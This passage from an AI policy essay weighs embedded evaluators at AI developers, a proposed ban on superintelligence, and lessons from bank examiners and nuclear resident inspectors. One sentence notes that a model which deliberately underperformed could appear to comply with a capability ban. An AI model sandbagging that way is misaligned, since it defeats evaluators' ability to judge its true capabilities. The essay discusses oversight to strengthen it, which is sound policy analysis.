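Developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare, partly because developers split text into tokens of different sizes. An evaluator could run every model on the same recent text that none had trained on and convert the results to a common unit, such as perplexity per character. This would show whether a model had crossed a threshold for prediction, but not what it gained in later training.

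In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest a version of pacing that would affect how companies divide their staff. It would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Evaluators would then have to decide which projects counted as risky, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe theirs as safety work. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they believe their version would be impossible without preparation.

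### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

The temporary pause would be the easier part for evaluators to check. A frontier training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks, and the data centre's operator has its own records of who used them. Evaluators could compare those records with the developer's account, chip purchases and electricity use. They would need a clear definition of "advanced" development, or a developer could keep improving an old model and call it maintenance.

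The permanent ban would be harder to enforce because evaluators would need an agreed test of when a system had passed human ability in general, and models already outperform people at some intellectual tasks while doing badly at others. Evaluators would also need to apply the test before the system existed, or at least before anyone used it, and a model that deliberately underperformed could seem to comply. Because a company that broke the ban in secret might gain an enormous advantage, enforcement would require something like the most demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, with inspectors looking for undisclosed computing sites as well as checking the declared ones.

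Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. His milder plan has powerful opponents. Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper called it an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. With a presidential veto likely, Wiblin suggests that Congress start with measures popular in both parties and with provisions in must-pass bills. He thinks whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting to Congress and even "kill switches" might attract large majorities. Whistleblower protection is the most useful of these for pacing, because an engineer is often the first to know that a company has started a run it promised to delay.

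### What bank examiners can and cannot stop

Amodei cites banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators, and American regulators have kept examiners inside the largest banks for decades. By law, examiners may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. Examination reports are mostly confidential, so the public learns little from them. METR can tell the public much more about its work at Anthropic, but it has no power to stop the company from doing anything.

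The Wells Fargo case shows how far those powers can go. To meet sales targets, the bank's employees opened possibly millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the bank's regulators, had examiners on site. The scandal became public in 2016, and the agency's own review in 2017 found that its examiners had known by early 2010 of about 700 internal complaints about sales incentives and had not followed them up properly.

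In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017 until it had improved its governance and risk management. An independent third party had to review the improvements before the limit could end. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025.

This is a limit on a structural choice, and an outsider's review was one of the conditions for removing it. An equivalent for AI might bar a developer from training anything larger than its current model until an evaluator confirmed that the developer's monitoring worked. But the Federal Reserve acted after the harm, about eight years after another agency's examiners heard the first complaints. Customers could get their money back, but a similar delay with a dangerous model could do much more harm.

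In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser examined whether closer supervision makes ordinary banks safer. Supervisors spend more time on banks that already worry them, so simply comparing closely watched banks with others would not answer the question. The economists instead compared similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each district, so one bank can receive more attention than a similar bank elsewhere simply because its neighbours are smaller.

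The banks that received more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and more stable results, and they suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which weakens the claim that supervision must hurt a business. These results support the hope that embedded evaluators will make AI developers more careful, but they give less reason to expect that evaluators will slow a company down. The comparison with AI is loose because bank supervisors had decades of data on how loans go wrong, and the banks knew that the supervisors' agencies could punish them.

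Silicon Valley Bank was under supervision when it collapsed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Its assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, from about $71 billion to $211 billion. Supervisors had found weaknesses in how it managed its cash and its exposure to interest rates, but they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough, and 31 supervisory findings were still open at the time. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's management first, but it also found that supervisors had failed to grasp how serious the problems were and had been slow to act on the ones they saw.

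Growth was a large part of the trouble, because a bank that triples in size in two years soon needs a different kind of supervision. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If an evaluator takes a quarter to write a report and an agency takes another to respond, the report could easily be out of date by the time the agency acts.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

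"Employee-like access" has a close legal precedent in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating plants, and its rules entitle them to immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The company must give them office space, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Altman did not specify which employees he meant when he promised such access. A plant operator cannot negotiate the inspectors' access, because the right comes with the licence.

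The commission can also change, suspend or revoke that licence. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. No AI evaluator in the United States is backed by comparable enforcement powers.

Even having inspectors in place and the power to close a plant has not always been enough. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's staff had been so worried about cracks in that part of the reactor that they drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but they then let it run until February. The commission's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to the company had largely driven that decision. The agency hesitated to impose that cost over a danger it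 could not yet prove.

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a nuclear plant, so the commission has a say in the most important structural choice, whether to build at all, before any resident inspector arrives. An AI developer in the United States needs no such permission to start a training run. Embedding evaluators with developers copies the resident inspector but not the licence, so it gives a regulator no say in whether the run starts.

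### What monitoring contributes

One argument for embedded evaluators is that they make later limits enforceable. Amodei calls them the "key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic had argued in June for a globally coordinated slowdown. Scientific American noted that such a slowdown would need a credible way to show that the leading labs had slowed. Two competitors that both want to wait have the same problem, since neither can safely wait if it suspects the other is cheating.

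The evidence from banking supports this view. The limit on Wells Fargo's assets would have had little effect if nobody could measure them or review the bank's reforms. A government that imposed a waiting period would likewise have trouble enforcing it without people who already knew how each developer's logs worked.

Even if a limit can be verified, someone still has to impose it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have supported is an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. To test whether Anthropic will act, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the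 essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it in public.

Other critics fear that monitoring will mainly make risky development look respectable. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Quoted in Common Dreams, they say that approving models one at a time could therefore lead to "safety-washing", with companies carrying on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". thezvi supports mandatory tests and audits but has a related concern that they may lack enforcement power.

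This criticism is partly right, because Anthropic can truthfully say that METR works in its offices, and a customer may take that as a sign of safety even if METR is alarmed by what it finds. But METR said publicly that Anthropic's risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, and a company looking only for approval would not have chosen that finding. Evaluators can lend a company legitimacy only as long as they keep quiet or find little, so their right to publish is very important.

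Exposure might also change developers' conduct without legal power. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on a similar effect. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Evaluators could strengthen this effect by confirming which companies follow the safety practices they advertise.

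Exposure does seem to get operational problems fixed. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses that METR's evaluator found, and OpenAI said it had done the same after its own review. These repairs were a small burden compared with losing six weeks of training. There is hardly any evidence that exposure alone has changed a structural choice. The study of banks doesn't provide any, because the supervisors in it had legal authority.

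On balance, the strongest of these arguments is that monitoring prepares for enforceable limits, but it holds only if a government then sets those limits and is willing to enforce them when a company would lose money. Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse show how easily a government can lack that willingness. Until such limits exist, exposure will probably make developers carry out their plans more carefully but do little to change the plans.

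There will be a small test in January of how much evaluators can add without a law. Anthropic has said it will start pretraining its next model only if it is satisfied with its security, which leaves the company to judge itself. It could publish its conditions beforehand and let METR report whether it had met them. Anthropic would still make the decision, but the public would know if it had gone ahead without meeting its own standard.
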